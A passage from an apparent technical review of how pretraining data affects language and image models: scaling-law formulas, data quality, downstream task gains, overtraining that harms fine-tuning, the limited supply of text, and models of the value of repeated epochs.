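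Suppose the correlation between tokens *n* positions apart weakens as *n*^−*r*. It is useful only if it stands out from sampling noise, which is proportional to 1/√*D* for a dataset of *D* tokens. Setting the two equal shows that the usable context grows as *D*^(1/(2*r*)). If avoidable loss falls as *n*^−γ with a context of *n* tokens, and the model quickly learns to use that context well, the avoidable loss is proportional to *D*^(−γ/(2*r*)).

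| Corpus | γ | *r* | Predicted data exponent | Data needed to halve the avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 (± 0.013) | 42 times as much |
| WikiText, articles from Wikipedia | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 (± 0.025) | 137 times as much |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers on samples of different sizes and found learning curves consistent with both predictions. The theory also predicts how the loss falls at each context length. After they rescaled the curves for different context lengths using only γ and *r*, the curves nearly coincided, which is a harder test than matching one slope.

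The prediction uses no constants fitted to the learning curve, but it needs trained models because nobody can measure γ by counting long passages. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the model trained on the most data and checked that different architectures gave similar values. Their experiments reached usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens. It is unknown whether the same mechanism governs models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens. The predicted exponents are well below those fitted to the Chinchilla runs, but the corpora and training methods differ too much for this to count against the theory.

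### Bryant and Liu's objections

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, argue that the Chinchilla formula has three structural faults, which matter most when data is scarce.

The loss that the formula predicts grows without limit as the amount of data shrinks. A model that guesses uniformly among 32,000 tokens has a loss of 10.4 nats, and an untrained model should do about as well. With the original constants, the formula predicts a higher loss than this for any model trained on fewer than about 750,000 tokens.

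The formula also cannot represent overfitting. At a fixed amount of data, a larger *N* always lowers the predicted loss, but a real network that is too large for its dataset can memorise the data and do worse on new examples.

Finally, the formula uses a single *D* for both the number of examples a model has seen and the number of distinct examples available (*U*). These numbers differ once training repeats data.

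Bryant and Liu propose a replacement with eight fitted constants and separate terms for *D* and *U*:

*L* = *E* + (*L*₀ − *E*) × *h*/(1 + *h*), where *h* = *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β + *cN*^γ/*U*^δ.

*L*₀ is the loss from uninformed guessing, which the vocabulary size determines. The three parts of *h* represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. If *h* is very large, *h*/(1 + *h*) is close to 1 and the loss approaches *L*₀. If *h* is small and distinct data is plentiful, the formula reduces to Chinchilla's. The formula separates the two meanings of infinite data, because letting *U* grow without limit removes only the overfitting term, and the term for short training remains.

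They compared the new formula with five others on nine sets of training runs. Four sets came from their own experiments with repeated data, covering images, physics simulations and TinyStories, and five came from published language-model studies. They tested each set twice, fitting the formulas to some of the runs and predicting the loss of those that used the most compute in one test and those with the most distinct data in the other. The new formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests, by a median factor of 1.5 over the best competitor. For the Chinchilla runs that used the most compute, its error was about 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for the original formula.

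One of the new formula's two failures was on the TinyStories runs that used the most compute, where its error was about 18% and the best competitor's was about 8%. TinyStories was the only language data in the paper's own experiments. The formula had the lower error, 6% against 8%, on an earlier set of language-model runs with repeated text, so the evidence for its main use is favourable but limited.

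The overfitting term is also contentious because it implies that, with a fixed corpus, ever larger models eventually do no better than guessing. Kaplan and colleagues assumed that a larger model should always do at least as well as a smaller one if training stops at the right moment. Bryant and Liu also used the lowest loss recorded during training, but still found that networks trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits did best at around 250,000 parameters. Whether larger models do worse may depend on regularisation, the methods that discourage a network from memorising, which Bryant and Liu held fixed within each fit.

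A formula with separate terms for distinct data and training can also account for prices. In an example by Bryant and Liu, making data 1,000 times as expensive relative to compute raises the best number of epochs from about three to about 1,250 and makes the best model and corpus much smaller. They chose the overfitting constants for illustration, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

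### How much the choice of data changes the curve

The constants in a scaling law depend on the corpus. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, and on computer code, and again found that model size and data should grow in equal proportions. The rate at which loss falls with more data varies more between corpora. Cagnetta and colleagues predict that halving the avoidable loss takes more than three times as large an increase in data for Wikipedia articles as for simple children's stories.

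A corpus with a steeper loss curve is not necessarily better. Children's stories may be quicker to learn because they contain less information. Filtering all the difficult text out of a corpus could also steepen its curve while making the resulting model less useful.

Filtering can also reduce *B*, which lowers the curve without changing its slope. With the refitted data exponent of 0.366, a 10% lower *B* reduces loss as much as training on 33% more tokens. With the original exponent of 0.285, the equivalent is 45% more tokens, because loss falls more slowly with added data when the curve is shallower.

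The filter also reduces the amount of training data if the developer would otherwise have used the text it removes. Discarding half of the tokens raises the data term by 29% with the refitted exponent, so *B* has to fall by at least 22% to compensate. If the corpus is much larger than the training run needs, discarding half of it does not raise the data term in this calculation, and any reduction in *B* lowers the predicted loss.

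For a fixed compute budget, better data should also favour a larger model trained on fewer tokens. In the formula, the best number of tokens per parameter is proportional to *B*^(2/(α+β)), so a 10% lower *B* reduces it by about a quarter, from 18 to 14 for Gopher's budget. This agrees with a 2024 finding by Bi and others, cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, that higher-quality data calls for fewer tokens per parameter.

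These effects are hard to measure fairly because filtering a corpus also changes any test text held out from it. Simple, repetitive text has lower entropy, so a model can have a lower loss on it without being any better. Comparing corpora therefore requires a common test set. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, for instance, scores its models on Paloma, a separate collection of texts. The choice of test set still matters. Kaplan and colleagues found that models trained on one web corpus had a higher loss on books and Wikipedia than on that corpus, with a roughly constant gap that more training on the same corpus would not remove.

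Careful data selection would help more if it made the curve itself steeper, because the benefit would then grow with scale. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent, but suggested trying data filtering. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sorscher and others in which loss fell faster than a power law when researchers selected the training examples well.

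## How downstream performance depends on the amount of pretraining data

When more pretraining text lowers a model's average loss by 0.05 nats per token, the gain could come from better grammar, more factual knowledge, or a change users wouldn't notice. To find out which tasks benefit, researchers have to pretrain similar models on different amounts of data and compare them on the same tests.

### From a million words to 30 billion

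In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) compared versions of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, pretrained on different amounts of text. They tested 12 models, three for each of four corpus sizes from 1 million to 1 billion words, along with the published RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion words.

For some tests, they trained a small classifier on the model's frozen representations to see whether it could predict features such as parts of speech. Another test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one place. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and the model should assign that one a higher probability. They also fine-tuned the models on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that includes yes-or-no questions about a passage.

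| Ability | Test | When it improved |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Classifier on frozen features | 90% of the gain by about 10 million words |
| Word and sentence meaning | Classifier on frozen features | Still rising slightly after 100 million |
| Judging grammar | BLiMP | Mostly between 1 million and 100 million, then only 6 more points |
| Common sense | Classifier on frozen features | Mainly between 1 billion and 30 billion |
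| Language understanding | Fine-tuning on SuperGLUE | For most tasks, fastest beyond 1 billion and still rising at 30 billion |

In the common-sense test, a model must work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The jug did not fit in the cupboard because it was too tall". The result on this test is the least certain, because it comes from a single task with known quirks. Also, no models were trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, and the largest corpus added news and web pages to the books and Wikipedia articles in the smaller ones. Some of the late gains may therefore come from the kind of text rather than the amount.

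The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, covers the lower end of this range. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a child encounters, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that a model with a standard GPT-2 design averaged 49.1 on the language tasks with 10 million words and 55.4 with 100 million. Its score for resembling human readers and learners fell from 19.8 to 17.1.

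Some of the models trained on 100 million words were comparable to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but they fell short of it on language understanding. On EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge where guessing gives 50%, scores stayed below 60%. The organisers had hoped to replace fine-tuning with prompts, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They cite work by Olsson and others in which the internal mechanism behind this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

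Entrants also submitted copies of their models saved during training. BLiMP scores rose throughout. The ability to form the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed" did not change for the first 10 million to 50 million words, then began to improve. Performance at tracking which objects were in which box seemed to fall before it rose, although *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats this test and EWoK as supplementary because they appear noisy. These word counts include repeats, and the rules allowed ten passes over the corpus, so once a model has read its whole corpus, later scores show the effect of more training on the same text.

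How much text a model needs to learn an ability also depends on the training method. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of the competition's first round beat Llama 2 on the competition's tests with a tiny fraction of Llama 2's training data. The standard corpora have so far been in English, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new track that also covers Dutch and Chinese.

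### Pretraining as a multiplier of fine-tuning data

Someone who already has data for a task may want to know how much more of it pretraining is worth. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained transformers on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on Python code. They then worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without pretraining. If *F* is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and *T* is the number of additional characters that pretraining was worth, they found that

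*T* = 19,000 × *F*^0.18 × *N*^0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, *T* is about 142 million, so pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data by about 475. Hernandez and colleagues' plot of this case shows a multiplier of about 1,000, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two. The formula's multiplier falls to about 72 with ten times as much Python and rises to about 1,140 with ten times as many parameters.

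Pretraining on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages helped more. The constant rises to 210,000 and the exponent on *F* falls to 0.096, which gives a multiplier of about 1,800 in the same example. Other programming languages resemble Python more than English does, which probably explains some of the difference. But the code collection was also ten times as large as the text corpus (240 billion characters against 24 billion), so size may explain some of it too.

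The formula applies only when data for the task is scarce. Pretraining could hurt performance when that data was plentiful. With more than 100 million characters of Python to train on, models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained on text first. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" and compare pretraining to a bad starting point that the model has trouble recovering from. They did not test whether better training settings would fix the problem, and larger models may behave differently.

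The formula has no term for the amount of pretraining text because the experiments kept each corpus fixed and varied only the model and the fine-tuning data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula for comparing the value of more pretraining data with that of more fine-tuning data. It also estimates a "transfer gap" between the pretraining and fine-tuning distributions, which limits how much pretraining can help. For image tasks, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the amount of pretraining data had the largest effect on downstream performance, followed by model size and then the amount of fine-tuning data.

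### Saturation on image tasks

Even a large effect of pretraining data can run out. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, pooled results from more than 4,800 image models with 10 million to 10 billion parameters. These models had learned to classify labelled images from one of two collections, the larger of which, JFT, has 303 million images in 18,000 classes. Abnar and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on its pretraining collection with its accuracy on other tasks, usually after fitting a linear predictor to frozen features with at most 25 examples per class. The best results for each task followed the formula

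downstream error = *k* × (pretraining error)^α + floor.

For many tasks the error floor was well above zero, so even a model that classified its pretraining images perfectly would still make many mistakes on them. These floors are extrapolations, but performance on several tasks stopped improving within the range of the experiments. Ambiguous test images cannot fully explain the floors, because the floor for a task changed with the pretraining collection and with the number of labelled examples.

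To isolate the effect of data, Abnar and colleagues trained further models on 2% to 100% of JFT, or about 6 million to 303 million images. They separately varied model size and training time. For a given downstream task, all three changes moved results along the same curve of downstream accuracy against JFT accuracy, so more images helped only as much as they improved accuracy on JFT. Accuracy levelled off early for classifying tissue samples and types of land use, while gains in recognising car models diminished more gradually.

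Other settings could move a model off the curve. Increasing weight decay on the last layer beyond a certain point lowered accuracy on JFT but raised it on some other tasks. Liu and colleagues found a related effect in language models, where accuracy on several tasks kept rising with model size after the pretraining loss stopped changing.

Abnar and colleagues studied labelled pretraining, which is the main limit on applying their results to unlabelled data. Training a network to separate 18,000 classes does little to preserve details that don't help with that task, and a self-supervised network might keep more of them.

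### When loss does not predict the task

Developers want to predict a large model's performance on a task from the pretraining losses and task scores of small models. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and others to see how often this is possible. Performance on only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern or had no trend.

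More than 39% of tasks may benefit from more data, because a sudden jump is also an improvement, even though it is hard to forecast. Some flat results may also arise because the models are too similar. Lourie and colleagues found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in a second collection of models whose losses covered a narrow range, but accuracy did improve in Gadre and others' models, which covered a wider range.

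The choice of text for measuring loss can change which pretraining corpus looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models pretrained on C4's web pages with models pretrained on RedPajama, another large corpus. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, the two groups had about the same accuracy at any given loss on C4. At the same loss on computer code, however, the C4 models appeared much better, probably because a model can be bad at predicting code without being any worse at finishing everyday passages. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which corpus looked better.

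The results also depend on details of the test. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose smoothly in one study but went up and down in another, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in other ways.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) contrasts these results with a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and others that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. Comparing different corpora therefore seems to be one major source of irregular trends. It can't be the only one, since Lourie and colleagues also found such trends when both the pretraining data and the text for measuring loss stayed the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* adds that better metrics remove some of the irregularity, but not all.

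### Models that become harder to fine-tune

Longer pretraining can also improve a model yet leave it worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied versions of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, saved at different points during pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, however, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. It performed about as well as a version with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this effect "catastrophic overtraining".

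When the same models were fine-tuned to take images as input, their scores on image tasks kept rising with more pretraining, but they lost more of their other abilities. Seven-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no such harm from instruction tuning. They had seen at most about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the problem appeared in OLMo-1B at roughly 2,500. If this ratio is what matters, which nobody has established, a seven-billion-parameter model would reach the same point at about 17 trillion tokens, less than half the 36 trillion used to pretrain Qwen3-8B.

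The copies of OLMo-1B came from a single training run, so they differed in learning rate (the size of each training step) as well as in the number of tokens. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained small models from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. Adding a given amount of random noise to the parameters did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. With enough noise, the loss on ordinary web text fell as pretraining got longer, then rose.

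They explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns *d* features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise in its parameters. If each parameter receives noise of variance γ², this adds 2*d*γ²σ to the error, so learning the feature reduces the total error only if σ is greater than 2*d*γ². With 100 features and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. A feature of strength 1 removes 1 unit of error and adds 0.5, while one of strength 0.2 removes 0.04 and adds 0.1. With longer pretraining, the network eventually learns features below the threshold, and each one increases its error under noise.

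Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the problem mainly to how developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. They focus on sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves upwards around the model's current parameters. In the standard theory of gradient descent, training with learning rate η cannot settle where sharpness is much above 2/η, because each step overshoots. Halving the learning rate doubles this limit and lets the model move into a sharper region, where later changes to the parameters do more harm.

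Rofin and colleagues' best evidence comes from SmolLM3, an open three-billion-parameter model. Its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Sharpness stayed steady while the learning rate was constant, however many tokens the model processed, and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that most of their models had 1 to 3 billion parameters.

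Springer and colleagues' small models are harder to explain this way, because they all ended with a learning rate of zero, yet the ones trained for longer were more fragile. But the longer runs also took more steps at low learning rates, so these experiments don't fully separate the two explanations.

Either way, the damage depends partly on how developers train and fine-tune:

- Rofin and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with a lower learning rate forgot less, even when they fitted the fine-tuning data equally well. Springer and colleagues warn that too low a rate can prevent a model from learning the new task.
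- *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced the damage by switching gradually from pretraining to fine-tuning, or by mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data.
- *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes keeping the learning rate constant throughout pretraining. Its experiments include one-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the Chinchilla recommendation.

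Other studies also found limits to the benefits of longer pretraining. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) measured how much small disturbances during fine-tuning change the final model. Longer pretraining made small image models less sensitive to these disturbances, but did not do so consistently for language models. *EvoLM* (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 20 billion to 320 billion tokens and found diminishing returns on reasoning tasks, and possibly some decline, after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its four-billion-parameter models did worse than the smaller ones when pretrained on few tokens, but with 160 billion tokens they scored 26.4% after fine-tuning on tasks like those in the fine-tuning data, compared with 14.2% for the smaller model.

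### Billions of images without labels

Early work on self-supervised vision raised doubts about whether pretraining would remain useful as labelled collections grew. In *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, Newell and Deng (2020) used computer-generated pictures of objects such as chairs and aeroplanes, so they could produce as many labels as they wanted. They defined the utility of pretraining by the labels it saved. If a network without pretraining needs 3,000 labels to match a pretrained one with 1,000, the utility is 3,000/1,000 − 1 = 2. Across four pretraining methods and four tasks, utility usually fell towards zero as labels were added, before the network without pretraining had reached its best accuracy. Pretraining helped more with larger networks and more varied images. Newell and Deng did not test the effect of adding unlabelled images.

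Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, did test this at a large scale. They trained Web-DINO, a family of self-supervised models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion web images without captions. They then froze each model, connected it to a language model and asked questions about pictures from 16 benchmarks. For the largest model, they varied the number of images it saw during training from 1 billion to 8 billion:

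| Type of question | Effect of seeing more images |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Little gain after 2 billion |
| Visual detail | Sharp gain up to 2 billion, then level |
| General | Small gains up to 4 billion |
| Reading text and charts | Still improving at 8 billion |

The collection has only 2 billion distinct images, so a model that saw 8 billion went through it four times. The later gains in reading text therefore came from repeated images, and the experiment does not show what 8 billion distinct images would have done. Fan and colleagues also used a method called CLIP to train models on the same images with their captions. At 7 billion parameters, Web-DINO did better on average than CLIP after seeing the same number of images, which suggests that captions are not essential at this scale.

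When Fan and colleagues instead trained on a small collection, ImageNet, for 300 passes, results were worse on every measure and larger models did no better than smaller ones. ImageNet has about 1.3 million images, so these models saw fewer than 400 million in total, counting repeats. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of less varied data from that of shorter training.

However, Web-DINO only roughly matched DINOv2, an earlier model trained on a much smaller collection, on traditional tasks such as classifying photographs and outlining objects. Fan and colleagues point out that DINOv2's training images resemble these benchmarks more closely. The two models also handle image resolution differently, so the comparison is only indirect evidence that training on images similar to the benchmark can make up for having fewer of them. DINOv3's developers combined the two approaches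 by selecting their training images from a much larger pool.

### Tasks that keep improving and tasks that level off

Some tasks need more pretraining data than others partly because what they require appears less often in the corpus. Zhang and colleagues found that models learned agreement, as in "the dogs bark", almost entirely between 1 million and 10 million words. Questions like "What did she say he bought?", where "what" is the object of a verb several words later, took up to 100 million. Most sentences contain at least one example of agreement, often between neighbouring words, while such questions are rarer and connect words that are further apart. Reading text in images may follow the same pattern, since many photographs contain no writing. Fan and colleagues found that training on a higher proportion of images with text especially improved this ability. Rare facts are an extreme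 case, as the *NanoKnow* experiments showed.

More data does not help much when the pretraining task makes little use of the features the downstream task needs. Abnar and colleagues tested this by fitting their linear predictor to different layers of the same network. For ImageNet photographs, which resemble JFT, later layers gave better results. For tissue samples, the fifth or sixth layer worked better than the last. Early layers detect general patterns such as edges and textures, whereas later ones respond to finer distinctions useful for the pretraining images. Adding more everyday photographs mainly improves those later distinctions, so a pathologist would probably gain more from adding tissue images.

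Some curves flatten because the model is already close to the best possible score. Zhang and colleagues' models were within 9 percentage points of human accuracy on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, which left little room for improvement from the next 30 billion. But even the models trained on the largest corpus had difficulty with BLiMP's quantifier sentences, such as "Nobody ate more than two cookies", which is acceptable, and "Nobody ate at least two cookies", which sounds wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these contrasts may depend on knowledge of how people use language in context, which is hard to learn from text.

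Performance on a task can also stop improving because of what happens after pretraining. In the theory of frozen features, having few labels sets a minimum error that no amount of unlabelled data can reduce. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning destroyed some of what the model had learned from the additional text. If more pretraining data still improves the pretrained model but not the fine-tuned one, a developer should try more labels or gentler fine-tuning before collecting more text.

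## The supply of text and the value of repeating it

Developers can keep adding text to a pretraining corpus only while unused text remains. The number of tokens processed in training rose 120-fold in about five years, from 300 billion for GPT-3 in 2020 to 36 trillion for Qwen3-8B in 2025. (Companies seldom publish the figures for their strongest models.)

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), of the research group Epoch AI, estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human-written text, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started from the number of pages that search engines index and the average amount of text per page, then removed low-quality text and allowed for training on the rest more than once, so the figure already includes some repetition. If token counts kept growing as they did from GPT-3 to Qwen3-8B,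 a single training run would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2027. A stock of 1,000 trillion would last only about 15 months longer, so even a large error in the estimate would change the date little. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, cites a longer estimate from Epoch AI, that high-quality public text will run out within six years.

The supply of text is growing far too slowly to keep up with compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite growth of about 3% a year in web text and fourfold a year in pretraining compute. After three years at these rates, there would be 9% more text and 64 times as much compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, which divides extra compute about equally between model size and data, the best model would then train on eight times as many tokens. A developer whose corpus was originally just large enough for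 one pass would need 7.3 passes over the enlarged corpus.

Models can also improve without more text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law study, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Data may still be a limit, though, because algorithmic progress eases the shortage of text only where it helps models learn more from each token. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to process a token doesn't reduce the number of tokens a model needs, and a developer who uses the saved compute to train for longer will run out of text sooner.

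The shortage is much worse in some languages than in others. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese, according to figures Stan reports from W3Techs, which tracks the use of web technologies. Part of the problem is that large Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Douyin do not share their data with other developers. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields including healthcare, manufacturing and finance.

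### Four epochs for almost the price of one

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to use the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which first appeared in 2023, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens and varied how often they repeated the text. For a fixed amount of compute, training for up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as training on fresh text. With more repetition, the benefit of additional compute shrank and eventually disappeared.

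Their formula converts a repeated corpus into the number of fresh tokens that would have the same effect:

effective tokens = *U* × (1 + *c*(1 − e^(−*R*/*c*))).

Here *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of epochs after the first, and *c* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Each epoch adds about 94% as much as the one before. Two epochs are therefore worth 1.97 times the distinct tokens, four are worth 3.7 times, sixteen 10.6 times and forty 15.2 times. The total cannot exceed 16.4 times the distinct tokens, however many epochs are run.

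Muennighoff and colleagues predicted the loss by replacing *D* in the Chinchilla formula with the number of effective tokens. They discounted parameters in the same way, reasoning that a model too large for its corpus wastes some of its capacity. They advised developers short of data to favour smaller models and more epochs.

By this formula, the developer who needs 7.3 passes after three years would get the equivalent of 6.2 fresh corpora, so repetition would make up for most of the missing text, at least for a while.

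### When more epochs raise the loss

In this formula, repeats can become worthless but never harmful, because the number of effective tokens cannot fall. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. With enough repetition, however, the loss on new text began to rise, most of all for larger models trained on smaller corpora. Refitting Muennighoff and colleagues' formula to these runs gave a *c* of about 7.8, half the original value. Even then, the formula explained only 58% of the variation among runs with more than one epoch.

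Lovelace and colleagues instead count every repeated token as fresh in the Chinchilla formula and add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

penalty = *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*,

where *P* is a fitted constant of about 0.023. The penalty grows with each extra epoch and with the number of parameters per distinct token. This version has only one new constant, but it explains 95% of the variation among the multi-epoch runs. A version with four constants explains over 99%, and in that version each additional epoch does more damage than the last.

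The two approaches agree for a few epochs and then part. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million distinct tokens, the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted give these losses in nats:

| Epochs | Effective-tokens formula (*c* = 7.75) | Four-constant penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 3.32 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| 12 | 3.11 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 3.08 | 3.41 |

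Someone relying on the first formula would keep training, while the second puts the best stopping point near eight epochs.

A formula that fits past runs well may not predict the best settings for new ones, so Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each formula predicted would be best for a given budget. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the Chinchilla formula's choice was 700 million parameters and ten epochs, which gave a final loss of 3.02 nats. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula led to 950 million parameters, seven epochs and a loss of 2.96 nats, and the new formula led to 2.2 billion parameters, three epochs and a loss of 2.88 nats. The new formula's choice also did best on a set of downstream tasks, and its choices did best in the two smaller tests as well. The 2.2-billion-parameter model was about twice as large as any used to fit the formula, which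 makes the result more convincing.

This advice contradicts the earlier preference for smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the contradiction to the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues had used for the ordinary Chinchilla terms. Those constants came from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, and they explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs, which involve no repeated data. Constants fitted to the single-epoch runs explained 99%. The discount on surplus parameters had mostly been compensating for the poorly fitting constants. With the better constants, it practically vanished, and the original formula also favoured larger models and fewer epochs.

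### Whether larger models tolerate fewer epochs

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) tried to explain why studies disagree about repetition. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each repeated run with one epoch on the same text and with the same amount of training on fresh text. The first comparison measures how much repetition helps, and the second measures how far it falls short of fresh text.

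The cost depended almost entirely on *R* × *N*/*U*, the quantity in Lovelace and colleagues' simplest penalty. Chai and Xiong measured loss in bits per byte of text, which does not depend on how a tokenizer divides words, and found

excess loss over fresh text ≈ 0.02 × (*R* × *N*/*U*)^1.07.

A model trained for four epochs on a total of 20 tokens per parameter, about the Chinchilla ratio, has five distinct training tokens per parameter. *R* × *N*/*U* is then 3/5, and the excess loss is only about 0.01 bits per byte. This agrees with Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text.

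*R* × *N*/*U* also explains why studies disagree about whether larger models tolerate fewer epochs. If the corpus stays the same, doubling the model doubles this quantity, so larger models should tolerate fewer epochs. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion distinct tokens and found the lowest loss after about 15 epochs with 127 million parameters, but after fewer than four with 2 billion. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, *N*/*U* hardly changes. With 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models of 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A developer who finds the best number of epochs on a small model can therefore use it for a larger one only if the corpus grows too.

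Chai and Xiong also found that repeated tokens were worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones after about 2.7 × (*D*/*N*)^0.24 epochs, where *D*/*N* is the number of training tokens per parameter. That is 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10 at 300. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text at every budget they tried.

The developer who needs 7.3 passes looks worse off under these results than under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. If the model began with 20 distinct tokens per parameter and grew eightfold, the excess loss would be about 0.05 bits per byte, or roughly 0.14 nats per token if a token averages four bytes. The repeated tokens would be worth less than half as much as fresh ones. Both estimates are extrapolated from models hundreds of times smaller than the largest in use. Those models were also trained without weight decay or other regularisation,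 which can greatly reduce overfitting.

According to Chai and Xiong's fit, when the corpus is fixed and compute grows, it is best to increase model size and the number of epochs together. With half a billion distinct tokens, the lowest predicted loss came at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, more compute raised the predicted loss, however it was divided between parameters and epochs. The fit covers only models that processed at least five tokens per parameter. Lovelace and colleagues' 2.2-billion-parameter model, which succeeded on a corpus of the same size, processed less than one, so its success may not contradict the fit. Chai and Xiong accept that very large models trained briefly may do better still.

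The harm from repeating text depends on the order of the repeats and the type of text, as well as the number of repeats. Chai and Xiong found that reading one part of the corpus several times in a row before moving on raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with going through the whole corpus repeatedly. For a 59-million-parameter model, 16 epochs of computer code left the loss 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, whereas 16 epochs of books caused no rise. Code has more predictable tokens, and across seven sources repetition generally did more harm when the text was more predictable.

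### A ceiling that falls with scale

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept Muennighoff and colleagues' formula but let *c* vary with the model and the corpus. Their fit is

*c* ≈ 55,800 × (*U*/*N*)^−0.42 × *N*^−0.41.

With 20 distinct tokens per parameter, *c* is about 14 for a 30-million-parameter model and about 4 for a 600-million-parameter model. Unlimited repetition could therefore make a corpus as useful as one with about 15 times as many distinct tokens for the smaller model, but only about five times as many for the larger one.

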